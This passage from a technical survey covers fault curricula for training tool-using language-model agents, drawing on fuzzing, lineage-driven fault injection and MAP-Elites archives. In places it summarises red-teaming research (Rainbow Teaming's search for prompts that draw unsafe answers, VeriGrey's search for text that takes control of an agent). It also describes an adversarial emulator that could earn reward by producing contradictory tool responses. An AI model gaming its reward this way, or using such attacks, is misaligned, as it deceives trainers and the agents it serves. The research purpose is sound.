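However, a Controller can only find weaknesses that show up in the trajectories, and *SENTINEL* lists this as a limitation. If the search tool never goes down during training, no trajectory will show that the agent can't cope with an outage. A fault curriculum built this way would need some randomly drawn faults to keep exposing new weaknesses.

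TRUSTEE's rule is closer to the severity schedules in the previous section. Each attempt scores −1, 0 or 1. The difficulty level, on a scale from 1 to 100, rises by 3 if a batch averages above 0.5 and falls by 3 if it averages below 0. This level controls how many tools there are, how long the conversation is, how detailed the agent's instructions are, how much the user knows and how strict the grading is. To keep the tasks varied, each task has a 50% chance of drawing some of these settings at random within the current limits.

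An average of 0.5 can mean that three quarters of the attempts succeed and the rest fail badly, or that half succeed and the other half are nearly right. Tang and colleagues could add outages and stale prices as settings, but a single level couldn't give more practice on one than on the other. The grading is also less independent than in the other three systems. If the 8B model loses a booking while simulating the airline, it may miss the same mistake when grading the attempt.

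Chen, Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to plan routes across a grid with holes for two travellers that must not collide. After each round, the current checkpoint receives its failure rate and the kinds of failure for each of eight map sizes. For each size, it then sets the share of the 4,000 training maps, the density of holes, and how often one traveller has to wait for the other. A program corrects settings that break the rules and generates the maps. The study did not test tool use, so its results may not carry over to it.

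In the most successful version, the model gave only 5% of the maps to the largest and hardest size and later cut this to 3%, while raising the share of a middle size from 15% to 17.5%. It reasoned that failures alone don't make a map worth training on, which is also the idea behind learnability. In another version, Chen, Li and colleagues also gave the model its own explanation of its earlier choices, and it followed that explanation instead of the new failure counts. It is probably safer to give a model that designs environments the raw results without its earlier explanations.

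For tool faults, the model could fill in a similar form with the frequency, place and duration of each fault type. A program would then apply the faults, so even poor choices by the model couldn't produce contradictory tool responses.

### Mistakes by the emulator

An emulator can create unintended faults. Its responses may not reflect earlier actions. For example, after the agent books a seat, a later lookup may still show only the cancelled flight, so the agent books a second seat. The emulator may also invent a field, such as a refund flag that the real service doesn't have, and the agent may learn to rely on it.

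The responses may also look artificial, with booking references like ABC123 or an error message that mentions a simulation. An agent could then learn to recover from errors only when they look like this. TRUSTEE tells the emulator to use realistic names and identifiers instead of placeholders and to be consistent with earlier responses, but the emulator won't necessarily do so.

Even a low error rate matters in a long task. If an emulator makes a damaging mistake in 2% of its responses, and the mistakes are independent, about 22% of 12-call attempts contain at least one. This lowers an agent's success rate from 90% to 71%. The task's learnability rises from 0.09 to 0.21, so a curriculum that selects by learnability would favour the tasks where the emulator is least reliable.

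If an adversarial emulator is rewarded whenever the agent fails, it can earn that reward by making such mistakes. For example, it can offer a seat, accept the booking and then report that the seat never existed. Each response looks plausible on its own, but no agent could succeed. If the emulator also has access to the traveller's true goal, as TRUSTEE's does, it can withhold the specific flight that the traveller needs.

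Regret is only a partial safeguard here, because an emulator writes new responses for every attempt. PAIRED's antagonist might avoid the contradictions by luck, which would inflate the regret estimate.

There is little direct evidence on how often emulators make these mistakes. ToolEmu's 68.8% is the only human-validated figure for any of the systems in this section. It concerns whole failures, not single responses, so it can't be converted into an error rate per call.

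Tang and colleagues measured their emulator only through the agents it trained. With their default settings, an 8B agent scored 46.38% on multi-turn tasks. Allowing longer conversations during training lowered this to 44.25%, and offering more tools lowered it to 41.25%. They suggest that the emulator loses track when conversations are long or there are many tools. But the agent faced the same longer and more complicated tasks, so these scores don't show how much of the drop came from the emulator.

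### Keeping the state in a program

The most direct remedy is to let a program keep track of what has happened and to limit what the language model can write. In the flight example, a database would hold the seats, fares, bookings and payments. A stale price would then work like this:

1. The model specifies the fault: the first search after the cancellation returns fares that are 20 minutes old.
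2. The program runs the search and replaces the current fares with those from its own records, 20 minutes earlier.
3. A second program confirms that nothing except the fares has changed.
4. If the agent tries to book at $380, the booking tool looks up the current fare of $420 and rejects the payment.
5. At the end, the usual check reads the database to see whether the traveller has a valid booking.

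The agent still sees two different fares, but the difference has a cause, and a new search resolves it. The model could also write the rejection message, as long as a program checks every value in it against the database. Because the fault works the same way in each rollout, GRPO can compare the agent's attempts without the comparison being affected by variation in the emulator's answers.

Such environments already exist without the fault layer. AutoForge, EnvScaler and Agent World Model, all of which Tang and colleagues cite, use language models to build executable code and databases before training. Generated code can have bugs, but a bug usually behaves the same way each time, so it is easier to find than an emulator's occasional failure to keep track of earlier steps. Tang and colleagues object that building these environments takes a complex process and expensive proprietary models,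 and that the environments then stay fixed, so they may be too easy for strong agents and too hard for weak ones. A fault layer would help with the second objection, because the trainer could change the faults as the agent improves without changing the code.

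## How can software testing methods guide the search for faults?

Once a program applies the faults, choosing them is much like choosing test inputs for software. Engineers have long had the same problem with test inputs, because there are far too many to try and most reveal nothing. Coverage-guided fuzzing looks for inputs that make a program do something new. Lineage-driven fault injection starts from a successful run and works out which failures could have prevented its success.

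Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see what breaks. Meng, Pîrlea and colleagues, in *Greybox Fuzzing of Distributed Systems*, describe the version with feedback as a biased random search. In its usual form, it works as a loop:

1. Pick an input from a pool and change it slightly.
2. Run the program on the new input and record which branches of the code it reaches.
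3. If the program crashes, save the input as a bug report.
4. If it reaches a new branch without crashing, add the input to the pool.
5. Repeat until time runs out.

Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with four particular bytes. A random file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing. But if the program checks one byte at a time, each correct byte opens a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps the partly correct file and builds on it. It then needs a few thousand attempts on average.

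Faults can have the same step-by-step structure. A stale price in the partner search affects an agent only if it uses that search, which it mostly does when the main search is down. If a fuzzer keeps F2, the search outage, because it led to the first call to the partner search, the fuzzer can then add a stale price there. A severity schedule can miss this combination.

### What counts as new behaviour for an agent?

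Tracking which code branches run doesn't help measure a language model's behaviour, because the same network code runs whether the agent retries a search or gives up. Researchers have tried measuring neuron activity instead, for example the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. According to *RACC* (2026), these measures were designed for small networks and take too much computation for a large language model. *RACC* measures coverage in the model's internal representations, but it is meant for testing safety, not recovery from faults.

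A trainer can see how an agent responds to faults by looking at its trajectories. The table gives four possible measures for the flight example.

| What the fuzzer tracks | A new behaviour | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of tool calls | The agent calls the partner search after the main search | Calls in the same order with different arguments |
| Error-handling path | The agent answers a 503 error by switching tools for the first time | Faults that produce no error message |
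| State of the environment | The traveller has two bookings | Different mistakes that lead to the same state |
| Cluster of reasoning | The agent writes that the fare may be out of date | Reasoning that the agent doesn't write down |

Tool-call sequences are the easiest to record. *VeriGrey* (2026), a security tool that searches for malicious text able to take control of an agent, stores the sequences seen so far and uses them to choose which inputs to mutate further. Tool-call sequences would work poorly for F3, the stale price. An agent that books at the old fare and one that notices the fare has changed may make the same sequence of calls (search, pay, search again) and differ only in the arguments and written reasoning.

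Grouping the agent's explanations by meaning could catch such cases, but these groups are harder to define. The trainer would need a second model to do the grouping, and that model could misclassify a reworded explanation as a new idea.

Testers can also list in advance what the tests should cover. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) derives 403 such items for ten workflows from the declared connections between their 49 agents and 47 tools. Some items concern tools that an agent must not call, which would be useful in a fault curriculum because an outage can lead an agent to use a tool it has no permission for. But according to the paper, a workflow can have high structural coverage and still give poor responses.

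*Skill Coverage* (2026) builds its list of items from written instructions for agents. In the flight task, one item might be "check the fare again before paying". A language model labels whether the item came up in the trajectory, and the item counts as covered whether the agent followed it or broke it. The researchers compared the model's labels with human ones before using the model on a large scale.

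None of these measures has become a standard. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists coverage criteria for trajectories among the open problems in agent testing.

### MDPFuzz and its replication

Tests of smaller trained policies give more direct evidence on whether coverage helps. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) fuzzed five such policies in *MDPFuzz*, including two driving models and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each input was a starting situation, such as the positions of 100 vehicles, and a failure was usually a collision. They varied only this starting situation, because altering a scene midway could make it unrealistic. They also limited the changes so that a better policy could always have avoided the failure.

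MDPFuzz favours starting situations where a small change has a large effect on the reward. It mutates one, runs the policy, and records any crash. If there is no crash, it keeps the mutated start when the reward has fallen or when the run went through an unusual sequence of states. To judge how unusual a sequence is, it calculates

d = p(s₀) · ∏ₜ [ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ) ]

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the states, and p is a probability density estimated from earlier runs. Each ratio measures how typical a move from one state to the next is, so a low d means the policy has gone somewhere unfamiliar. The estimates come from Gaussian mixtures, which describe a distribution as a sum of bell curves. MDPFuzz updates them as it goes, so it doesn't have to compare each run with every earlier one.

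MDPFuzz found an average of 81 to 162 failures per model in 12 hours. It found far fewer when Pang and colleagues removed the coverage rule and kept only the reward rule.

Pang and colleagues also used the failures for training. They labelled the crash sequences from the collision-avoidance system with the correct actions, then fine-tuned the system on them along with random sequences. Another 12 hours of fuzzing found 29 crashes instead of 139, and performance from 3,000 ordinary starts stayed the same. This is close to what a fault curriculum would do, and the improvement shows that the crashes were useful training data. It doesn't show that guided search found better crashes than random testing would have, because they did not train a second system on crashes found by random testing.

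A replication by Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, contradicted the claim that coverage helps find failures. It found serious bugs in the original code. In a cooperative navigation game, for example, the code filled the pool with the final states of runs instead of the starting states. With the bugs fixed, the version without coverage found more failures than the version with it in three of the four environments tested.

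Mazouni and colleagues then rewrote both versions and compared them with random testing in seven environments, giving each method 5,000 tests. The version without coverage found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in every environment, including 175% more in aircraft collision avoidance and 33% more in driving. They also tried 20 other combinations of settings and found none that would justify the coverage rule.

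Both fuzzers beat random testing in six of the seven environments and tied with it in the seventh, a lunar landing task where the policy failed from only about 0.5% of starts. These failures were clustered, which should have helped a search that builds on earlier inputs, so the tie suggests that the mutations explored the space poorly.

In driving and cooperative navigation, Mazouni and colleagues saw that random testing seemed to find a wider range of failures than the fuzzers, which concentrated on particular clusters. They saw this in two-dimensional projections, which can be misleading. If the pattern is real, it matters more for training than for testing, since an agent that practises one cluster of faults may learn little about the others.

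Calculating coverage more than doubled MDPFuzz's running time in most environments. For a language-model agent, this extra time would be small compared with the time spent on rollouts, as it was in the slow driving simulator. But the version without coverage also did better when both versions ran the same number of tests, so faster coverage calculations wouldn't have changed the result.

The reward rule worked, but it needs adapting for agents whose final reward is either 0 or 1. If a mutated fault makes the agent fail, it is already a finding. If the agent succeeds, its reward is still 1, so the rule never adds anything to the pool. A trainer could compare success rates over several rollouts and keep a fault that lowers the rate from, say, eight out of eight to six out of eight. Partial credit would also help, because the fuzzer could keep faults that lower the reward without making the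 agent fail completely.

Some fuzzing of language-model agents does target reliability. ToolFuzz, which *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes briefly, has a language model write queries that test whether an agent's tools work reliably. But it searches over user queries, and a fault curriculum has to search over the faults that occur after a query is made.

### Working backwards from a success

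Fuzzing mutates an input and sees what happens. Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein (2015), in *Lineage-driven Fault Injection*, instead use a successful run to decide which faults are worth trying. They developed the method for distributed systems, in which many machines cooperate and any of them may crash or lose messages. Such a system tolerates faults because it has more than one way to produce the right result, so a fault set matters only if it blocks all of them. The method works as follows:

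1. Run the system without faults and confirm that the result is correct.
2. Trace backwards through every message and computation that contributed to the result. This record is its lineage. Each set of steps that is enough to produce the result is a support.
3. Write a logical formula with one clause for each known support. The clause is true if at least one part of that support fails.
4. Use a solver to find fault sets that make every clause true at once, and so break every known support.
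5. Run the system under one of these fault sets. If the result is wrong, the method has found a bug.
6. If the result is still correct, the system must have used a support that was not in the formula. Add a clause for it and return to step 4.

The search ends when it finds a bug or when no untested fault set satisfies the formula within the agreed limits, such as at most one crashed machine.

Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein tested a prototype called Molly on 14 fault-tolerant systems. It found critical bugs in seven of them, in many cases using at most a tenth as many runs as random fault injection. For the other seven, it guaranteed that the given inputs would trigger no such bug in runs up to a certain length. Random testing can't guarantee this without trying every combination of faults.

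The guarantee depends on complete lineage, which Molly could record only because the programs were written in Dedalus, a research language. Netflix could not rewrite its services in Dedalus, so Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) adapted the method to the company's live system, as they describe in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*.

Netflix already recorded which services took part in answering each request, but not the backups that would have stepped in if one had failed. The researchers therefore used experiments to find the backups. If the ratings service failed and the request still succeeded, the new record showed the substitute service, and they added this alternative to the formula. Experiments in which the request succeeded were also useful because they ruled out many later experiments.

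They also had to handle requests that they couldn't repeat exactly, so they grouped requests likely to use the same services and treated each group as repeats of one request. Because results varied, they ran each experiment on several requests and reported a bug only if more than 75% failed.

Success meant that the customer's device reported no error. Some faults also disabled the reporting, so the researchers counted a missing report as a failure. A fault curriculum could run into the same problem if an outage affected the database that the final check reads. The agent might then get a reward of 0 for a valid booking.

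The main case study was the request that starts the Netflix application and loads the first list of videos. Testing every combination of faults would have taken about 2¹⁰⁰ experiments. The method covered the space in just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures, several of which involved more than one fault. Alvaro and colleagues call these results preliminary. They didn't test how many experiments a random search would need to find the same 11 failures, which could be far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰.

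### The flight example as a formula

In the flight example, the agent can find a fare through the main search or the partner search. MAIN means that the main search is down, PARTNER means that the partner search is down, and PAY means that the payment service is down. For simplicity, we assume that the other tools always work.

In a run without faults, the agent uses the main search and pays. An outage in either service would break this support, so the first clause is

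MAIN ∨ PAY

where ∨ means "or". The trainer tries MAIN, which is F2, and the agent recovers by using the partner search. This success adds a second clause:

(MAIN ∨ PAY) ∧ (PARTNER ∨ PAY)

where ∧ means "and". The main search outage no longer satisfies the formula by itself, because the partner search is still available. The smallest fault sets that do are PAY alone, which is F4, and MAIN together with PARTNER.

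Suppose that, with both searches down, the agent rereads the airline's cancellation notice and books a replacement flight offered there. Let NOTICE mean that the notice is unavailable. This recovery adds the clause NOTICE ∨ PAY, so the trainer now has to disable all three sources of flights to break every known support. The table shows the whole search.

| Fault set tried | Result | Clause added | Smallest untested fault sets |
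|---|---|---|---|
| None | Success through the main search | MAIN ∨ PAY | MAIN; PAY |
| MAIN | Success through the partner search | PARTNER ∨ PAY | PAY; MAIN + PARTNER |
| PAY | Failure | None | MAIN + PARTNER |
| MAIN + PARTNER | Success through the cancellation notice | NOTICE ∨ PAY | MAIN + PARTNER + NOTICE |
| MAIN + PARTNER + NOTICE | Failure | None | None |

Here the trainer keeps testing after a failure so that it can find all the smallest fault sets that defeat the agent. This takes five experiments, although there are 16 combinations of four possible outages. The trainer never tests an outage in only the partner search, because the agent's usual route doesn't depend on it.

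Both fault sets that defeated the agent are unsolvable. A software engineer would want to know about them, since adding a second payment service would remove a real weakness. But they are useless for training unless the trainer adds such an alternative.

The formula is more useful for training if the trainer instead looks for a fault set that breaks the agent's usual route but leaves another known route intact. With payment outages excluded, the three flight sources have eight combinations of outages. Only three break the usual route and leave at least one other open: MAIN, MAIN + PARTNER, and MAIN + NOTICE. Each makes the agent practise recovering by a route that worked in an earlier run.

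### One success doesn't settle the matter

In the worked example, the search moved on to larger fault sets after a single success under F2. This is reasonable for a program that always reacts in the same way, but the agent succeeds under F2 only 45% of the time. One success therefore shows that a recovery exists, but not that the agent can do it reliably.

Netflix's rule, which requires more than 75% of rollouts to fail, wouldn't solve this problem. With eight rollouts, at least seven would have to fail. F2 would meet this threshold only 6% of the time, and F3, the stale price, about half the time. The search would usually drop F2, although it has the highest learnability of the five faults.

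A trainer could avoid this by keeping two records. One would list every route that has worked, since those routes stay possible as long as the environment doesn't change. The other would hold the agent's recent success rate under each fault set, which becomes outdated as training continues. The formula would use the routes to suggest fault sets, and the success rates would determine how often to train on each one.

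Randomness also makes coverage unreliable. MDPFuzz assumes a deterministic policy, and Mazouni and colleagues fixed the random settings of the simulators where they could. A language-model agent can take a different path on every attempt, even without a fault. Suppose it has ten equally likely sequences of tool calls for the undisturbed task. After eight rollouts, there is a 43% chance that the next one follows a sequence the fuzzer hasn't seen. A harmless fault such as F5, the duplicated field, would then enter the pool 43% of the time because of the agent's randomness alone.

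More clean rollouts would reduce these false discoveries. The fuzzer could also record only what the agent does right after the fault, such as retrying, switching tools, asking the traveller or giving up. This reduces the effect of chance variation but misses mistakes that appear several calls later.

### Tracing what the agent relied on

Lineage-driven fault injection requires knowing what contributed to a success. An agent's trajectory shows what the agent read, which isn't necessarily what it used. If the agent ran two flight searches and both offered the same seat, the booking might depend on either search, on both, or on a flight the traveller mentioned at the start.

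If the trainer assumed that every tool response mattered, the formula would produce many harmless faults, such as an outage in a baggage lookup that had no effect on the booking. Testing these faults would reveal the mistake but would take more rollouts. Leaving out a response that did matter is worse, because the search might never test a fault in it.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to reconstruct how an agent relied on false information. It covers 1,191 runs with faults, from five agent configurations on retail and airline tasks. In one type of fault, the tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it hasn't. The agent can discover this by rereading the reservation, which it may do before telling the customer that the change is complete, afterwards, or not at all.

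In 44 of the runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected fact in only 17 of these runs, and came too late to prevent that first use in the other 27. A record that lists only the tools called would show the same check in both cases. He and colleagues also found that automated analysis could often detect whether an agent had relied on the false information, but could not reliably identify when it first did so.

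A more direct way to measure influence is to change one tool response, rerun the agent from that point several times, and see whether its success rate falls. For a trajectory with 12 tool calls and eight reruns per call, this takes 96 partial rollouts. That is practical for a few important trajectories, but takes too much compute to do for every task in a curriculum.

The formula also works only for faults that remove something. F3 leaves every tool working but changes the price, so the agent can follow its usual route and still fail. The trainer could add a variable for "the main search returns an old price", but the effect of an old price depends on whether the agent checks the fare again before paying. Slow responses are similarly difficult, since the agent might tolerate a ten-second delay but fail after a sixty-second one. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) describes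 Netflix's later platform, which tests slowdowns as well as failures.

### New behaviour isn't always worth learning

Coverage is useful in ordinary fuzzing because new branches may contain new bugs. A fault curriculum needs situations that the agent can learn from, and novelty is a poor guide to those. Under F4, the payment outage, an agent might retry, search again, cancel a seat, look for refunds and contact support in a different order each time. A coverage-guided fuzzer would keep finding new sequences, although none of them can lead to a valid booking.

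Coverage can also lead the fuzzer to neglect a fault because the agent keeps failing in the same way, but repeated failure can be a sign that the agent needs more practice. For example, under F3, an agent may try to pay the old price every time and give up when the tool rejects it. Repeating this failure adds no coverage, so the fuzzer is not guided back to F3, even though F3 has the highest regret of the five faults.

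Coverage is therefore better for suggesting faults than for deciding how often to train on them. A trainer could use it to find combinations that random sampling rarely reaches, run a few rollouts under each, and choose among them by learnability. Keeping the best fault for each kind of behaviour, as an archive does, would stop one prolific fault such as F4 from filling the pool.

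## How can the fault set be kept varied?

A curriculum can become too narrow even when every fault in it is solvable and useful. Whether the trainer selects faults by failure, regret or learnability, near-copies of one fault can fill the top of the ranking. An archive avoids this by sorting faults into kinds and keeping the best of each kind.

### Why an adversary repeats itself

An adversary rewarded only when the agent fails has no incentive to try other faults once it finds one that works. Suppose the trainer has removed F4, and an adversary starts by proposing the other four flight faults equally often. Each round, it learns to imitate the proposals that made the agent fail, which multiplies each fault's share by the agent's failure rate under that fault before rescaling. If the agent doesn't change, the share of F3, the stale price, rises from 25% to 54% after one round and 98% after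 ten. F2, the search outage, almost disappears, although the agent fails under it more than half the time.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, studied this narrowing in a language model trained with GRPO to write attacks on another model. Tava measured the average distance between attacks with the same aim, as a fraction of the distance before training. After 12 updates to the attacking model, this fraction had fallen to 0.50 when the target model stayed fixed and to 0.89 when the target was also trained. Training the target therefore delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it.

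From the start, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks, and new attacks that resembled earlier successes succeeded 10–15 percentage points more often. Tava attributes the narrowing mainly to rewarding only success, but did not test a different reward. Each condition also had only one training run, so the exact figures may differ in a repeat.

### How an agent forgets and cycles

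The agent's own training can add to the problem. Suppose the adversary makes the main search return stale prices, and the agent learns to trust only the partner search. The adversary then makes the partner's prices stale, so the agent goes back to trusting the main search and forgets that its prices can be stale too. This cycle can repeat indefinitely. If the trainer mixes both faults, neither habit works reliably, and the agent has a reason to learn to check the fare before paying.

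Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, found that simulated robots could overfit to a single adversary. An agent trained against one adversary did well against it, but much worse against adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained against three did much better against unfamiliar adversaries. On a hopper with altered friction, the average score was 913 after training with one adversary and 1,598 with three. Randomizing mass and friction instead gave 1,636, so using several adversaries fixed a weakness of adversarial training but did not beat randomization on that robot.

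A trainer can also keep old adversaries and draw from them. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), programs compete for control of a simulated computer, and a language model evolves each new program against all the previous winners. The programs become more robust in general, although separate runs converge on similar behaviour.

But training against old opponents leaves less time to work on current weaknesses. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) trained wind-farm controllers against an adversary that falsified sensor readings. Some controllers trained only against the newest adversary lost the ability to work with accurate sensors, but the best controller trained this way was more robust than the best one trained against a pool of all earlier adversaries. In its worst case, it produced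 7.9% more power than the baseline strategy, while the weakest alternative lost 39%.

That experiment used two turbines and five wind conditions. The researchers also chose each method's best controller after testing them all, which favours a method with erratic results. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a card-game study, also found a small advantage for training against the current opponent instead of saved ones. Old faults are therefore worth storing, but the trainer shouldn't necessarily draw them as often as new ones.

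### How MAP-Elites works

The standard archive method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced for problems such as robot design. It belongs to a family called quality-diversity search, which looks for a collection of good and different solutions instead of a single best one. With faults, it works as follows:

1. Choose a quality score, such as learnability, and a few descriptors, which are the features in which the faults should differ.
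2. Divide each descriptor into categories or intervals. Every combination is one cell of the archive.
3. Generate some random faults, run the agent under each, and put each fault in the cell that matches its descriptors. If several belong in one cell, keep the one with the highest score.
4. Pick a stored fault at random, make a copy and change it slightly. This is a mutation.
5. Run the agent under the new fault to find its score and its cell.
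6. Store the new fault if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current occupant. Otherwise discard it.
7. Repeat from step 4.

A mutated fault can belong in a different cell of the archive from its parent, so faults found in one cell can help fill others. ACCEL also edits high-scoring environments, but it doesn't sort them into cells, so one kind of environment can crowd out the rest.

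### An archive for the flight example

The archive below has 12 cells, one for each combination of four fault types and three stages of the rebooking task. The score is learnability, p(1 − p). We assume that F1 (the timeout) and F5 (the duplicated field) occur while the agent reads the old reservation.

| | Reading the reservation | Searching for flights | Paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | F1: 0.09 | Empty | Empty |
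| Outage | Empty | F2: 0.2475 | Empty |
| Stale data | Empty | F3: 0.16 | Empty |
| Redundant data | F5: 0.03 | Empty | Empty |

Two numbers summarize the archive. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a fault, here 4 out of 12, or 33%. Total quality is the sum of the stored scores, here 0.53. The trainer then tries four mutations, with invented success rates:

| Mutation | Agent's success rate | Score | Result | Coverage | Total quality |
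|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3, with the time of the last update beside the price | 0.40 | 0.24 | Replaces F3 | 33% | 0.61 |
| F1 moved to the payment call, with a tool for checking the charge | 0.70 | 0.21 | Fills an empty cell | 42% | 0.82 |
| F2 moved to the payment service, which makes it F4 | 0 | 0 | Discarded | 42% | 0.82 |
| F2, with a vaguer error message | 0.30 | 0.21 | Discarded, because F2 scores higher | 42% | 0.82 |

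Discarding F4 requires an extra rule that a fault must score above zero. Without this rule, F4 would fill the empty cell and raise coverage to 50% even though the agent can learn nothing from it, so coverage should never be the only measure.

The first replacement also has a drawback, because it removes the original F3 from the archive. The original is harder and will be useful again once the agent has learned to read the update time. *RainbowPlus* (2025), which searches for adversarial prompts, keeps several entries in each cell. A fault archive could do the same and store an easier and a harder version.

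The trainer could also fill this small archive without MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune point out that the method is unnecessary if the searcher can set the descriptors directly and search them exhaustively. A trainer can choose to cause an outage at the payment stage, for example, so testing a few faults for each of the 12 cells would be enough. MAP-Elites is more useful when the cells depend on how the agent responds, because the trainer learns that only by running the agent.

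### Pairing environments with agents

POET, an earlier system, kept a varied set of environments along with an agent for each one. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested it on a two-legged walker that had to cross obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. It started with flat ground and repeated three operations:

1. **Create new courses.** Only courses whose own agent scored at least 200 could produce mutated copies. POET admitted a copy only if an agent scored between 50 and 300 on it, and gave priority to the most novel. A score of 230 counted as solving a course.
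2. **Train every agent** on its own course.
3. **Try the agents on one another's courses.** If a visiting agent did better than the resident, it took over the course.

About half of POET's attempts to replace a course's current agent with one from another course succeeded. In one case, an agent had learned to move in a crouch on flat ground. A copy of it learned to stand up on a course with stumps, and POET then moved the copy back to the flat course. After further training, the copy scored 349 on the flat course, while the crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training. Without these transfers, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category.

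Training from scratch failed on the hard courses that POET had solved, and so did a simple curriculum that raised the difficulty step by step toward each one. But these comparisons favour POET, because the researchers chose the test courses from those it had already solved. Each main run took about 10 days on 256 processor cores.

A trainer could easily apply the admission rule to faults by admitting only those that produce a mixed group of rollouts. Keeping a separate agent for every fault makes less sense for language models, because it takes a lot of compute and the goal is one agent that handles all the faults.

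### Mutation by a language model

Random changes work for numbers such as the height of a stump, but most random changes to a piece of text make it meaningless. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, had a language model make the changes instead. Their archive held prompts that caused a chat model to give unsafe answers, with ten categories of risk on one axis and ten styles of attack on the other. The method differs from basic MAP-Elites in three ways:

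- It chooses the target cell first, usually one with a low score, and asks the language model to rewrite a stored prompt to fit that cell.
- A second language model compares the answers to the new prompt and the stored one, and the prompt with the less safe answer stays. Comparing answers avoids the problem that a numerical score can reach its maximum and stop distinguishing between entries.
- A filter rejects rewrites that are too similar to the original.

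Removing the filter raised the share of prompts in the final archive that worked from 92% to 99%. It also made the prompts much more alike, because the method reused the same effective prompts in many cells. An archive can therefore have every cell filled and still contain a lot of repetition.

Samvelyan and colleagues then fine-tuned the chat model to give safe answers to prompts from 12 archives. On three held-back archives, the success rate of the attacks fell from 92% to 0.3%, and scores on general mathematics and knowledge tests hardly changed. But when they ran the whole search again against the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. The model had learned to resist the old kind of prompt, but a fresh search could still find weaknesses, so a fault curriculum needs both tests. The experiment didn't compare training on varied prompts with training on repetitive ones, so it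 doesn't show how much the variety helped.

The method also works for ordinary errors. Samvelyan and colleagues used it to search for trivia questions that a small model got wrong, comparing its answers with a larger model's, much as the flight example uses the reference solver. Rewriting stored questions filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for writing every question from scratch. Reusing stored entries can help even when the search can choose its target cell directly.

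### An archive that improved robot models

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to an archive of faults for training. Its method, Q-DEG, changes a simulated robot's surroundings, such as object positions, lighting and camera angle. The robots run on models that turn images and written instructions into movements.

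An environment's quality score is the fraction of its four rollouts that fail, or zero if all four fail. If the true failure rate is q, the expected score is q − q⁴, which is highest when the model fails about 63% of the time. The flight faults F2, F3 and F4 would have expected scores of 0.46, 0.39 and zero. The descriptors are two numbers computed from the model's internal activations at the start of a rollout, so environments count as different if the model processes them differently.

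Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own shortest successful attempt in each selected environment. They compared this with random changes and with a search that maximized failures without an archive. Each method had a budget of 3,200 rollouts. The table gives the average success rate over the standard tasks and held-out environments from all three methods.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Random changes | Failure search | Q-DEG |
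|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | 52.2% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| π₀.₅ | 67.2% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

The failure search found environments clustered around a few configurations, and training on them helped two of the three models less than training on random changes did. Q-DEG had the highest average for all three models, but its lead over the failure search was small for π₀.₅. On held-out environments from the failure search, π₀.₅ did better after training on that search's environments (69.2%) than on Q-DEG's (58.0%). All the methods made the models somewhat worse at the standard tasks.

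This is good evidence that variety can matter for training, but it comes from robots that learned by imitating their own successes. None of the archive studies described here trains a tool-using language model on ordinary faults such as outages and stale data.

### Scoring and sampling as the agent learns

Basic MAP-Elites never rescores a stored entry, which works for a fixed robot design but not for an agent that keeps learning. Once the agent has mastered F2, the archive still lists its old score of 0.2475, so another fault could replace it in that cell only by scoring almost the maximum of 0.25. The trainer therefore has to keep the scores current and revisit faults it has not used recently, as prioritized level replay does.

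Rescoring also corrects scores that were high by luck. With eight rollouts, a fault as easy as F1 has a 19% chance of scoring at least 0.19, twice its true value. If the trainer tries ten such faults for the same cell, there is an 87% chance that at least one scores that high, and the archive keeps the one with the highest score. Running a second set of rollouts before each replacement would catch many of these errors.

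The number of cells has to fit the rollout budget. Five fault types, four stages, three severities and three durations make 180 cells. Testing one fault per cell with eight rollouts takes 1,440 rollouts, before any mutations. Mouret (2018) notes in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations even in its usual applications. Learned predictions of the scores could replace some of these rollouts, but a few broad cells are more practical for most language-model agents.

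The trainer also has to decide how often to draw from each cell. In the flight archive after the four mutations, equal sampling would give F5 20% of the training, although the agent almost always succeeds there. Sampling in proportion to learnability would reduce F5's share to 4% and give F2 30%. Mixing the two methods would concentrate training on useful faults while keeping some practice on the others to guard against forgetting.

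*Rainbow Teaming* favours the cells with the lowest scores when searching for new faults. A search that did the same here would keep returning to the cell for payment outages, which stays empty because the task has no second payment service. A limit on failed attempts per cell would prevent this.

### Different words, same recovery

An archive can look varied and still teach only one skill. If the main search is down, the agent has to switch to the partner search whether it gets "service unavailable", "connection refused" or a blank response. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) similarly argues that most measures of diversity in training environments capture surface features, such as task descriptions, and may miss the abilities that a model learns. *T-MAP* (2026), which uses an archive to test tool-using agents for security weaknesses, also warns that entries in different cells can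 lead to the same sequence of tool calls.

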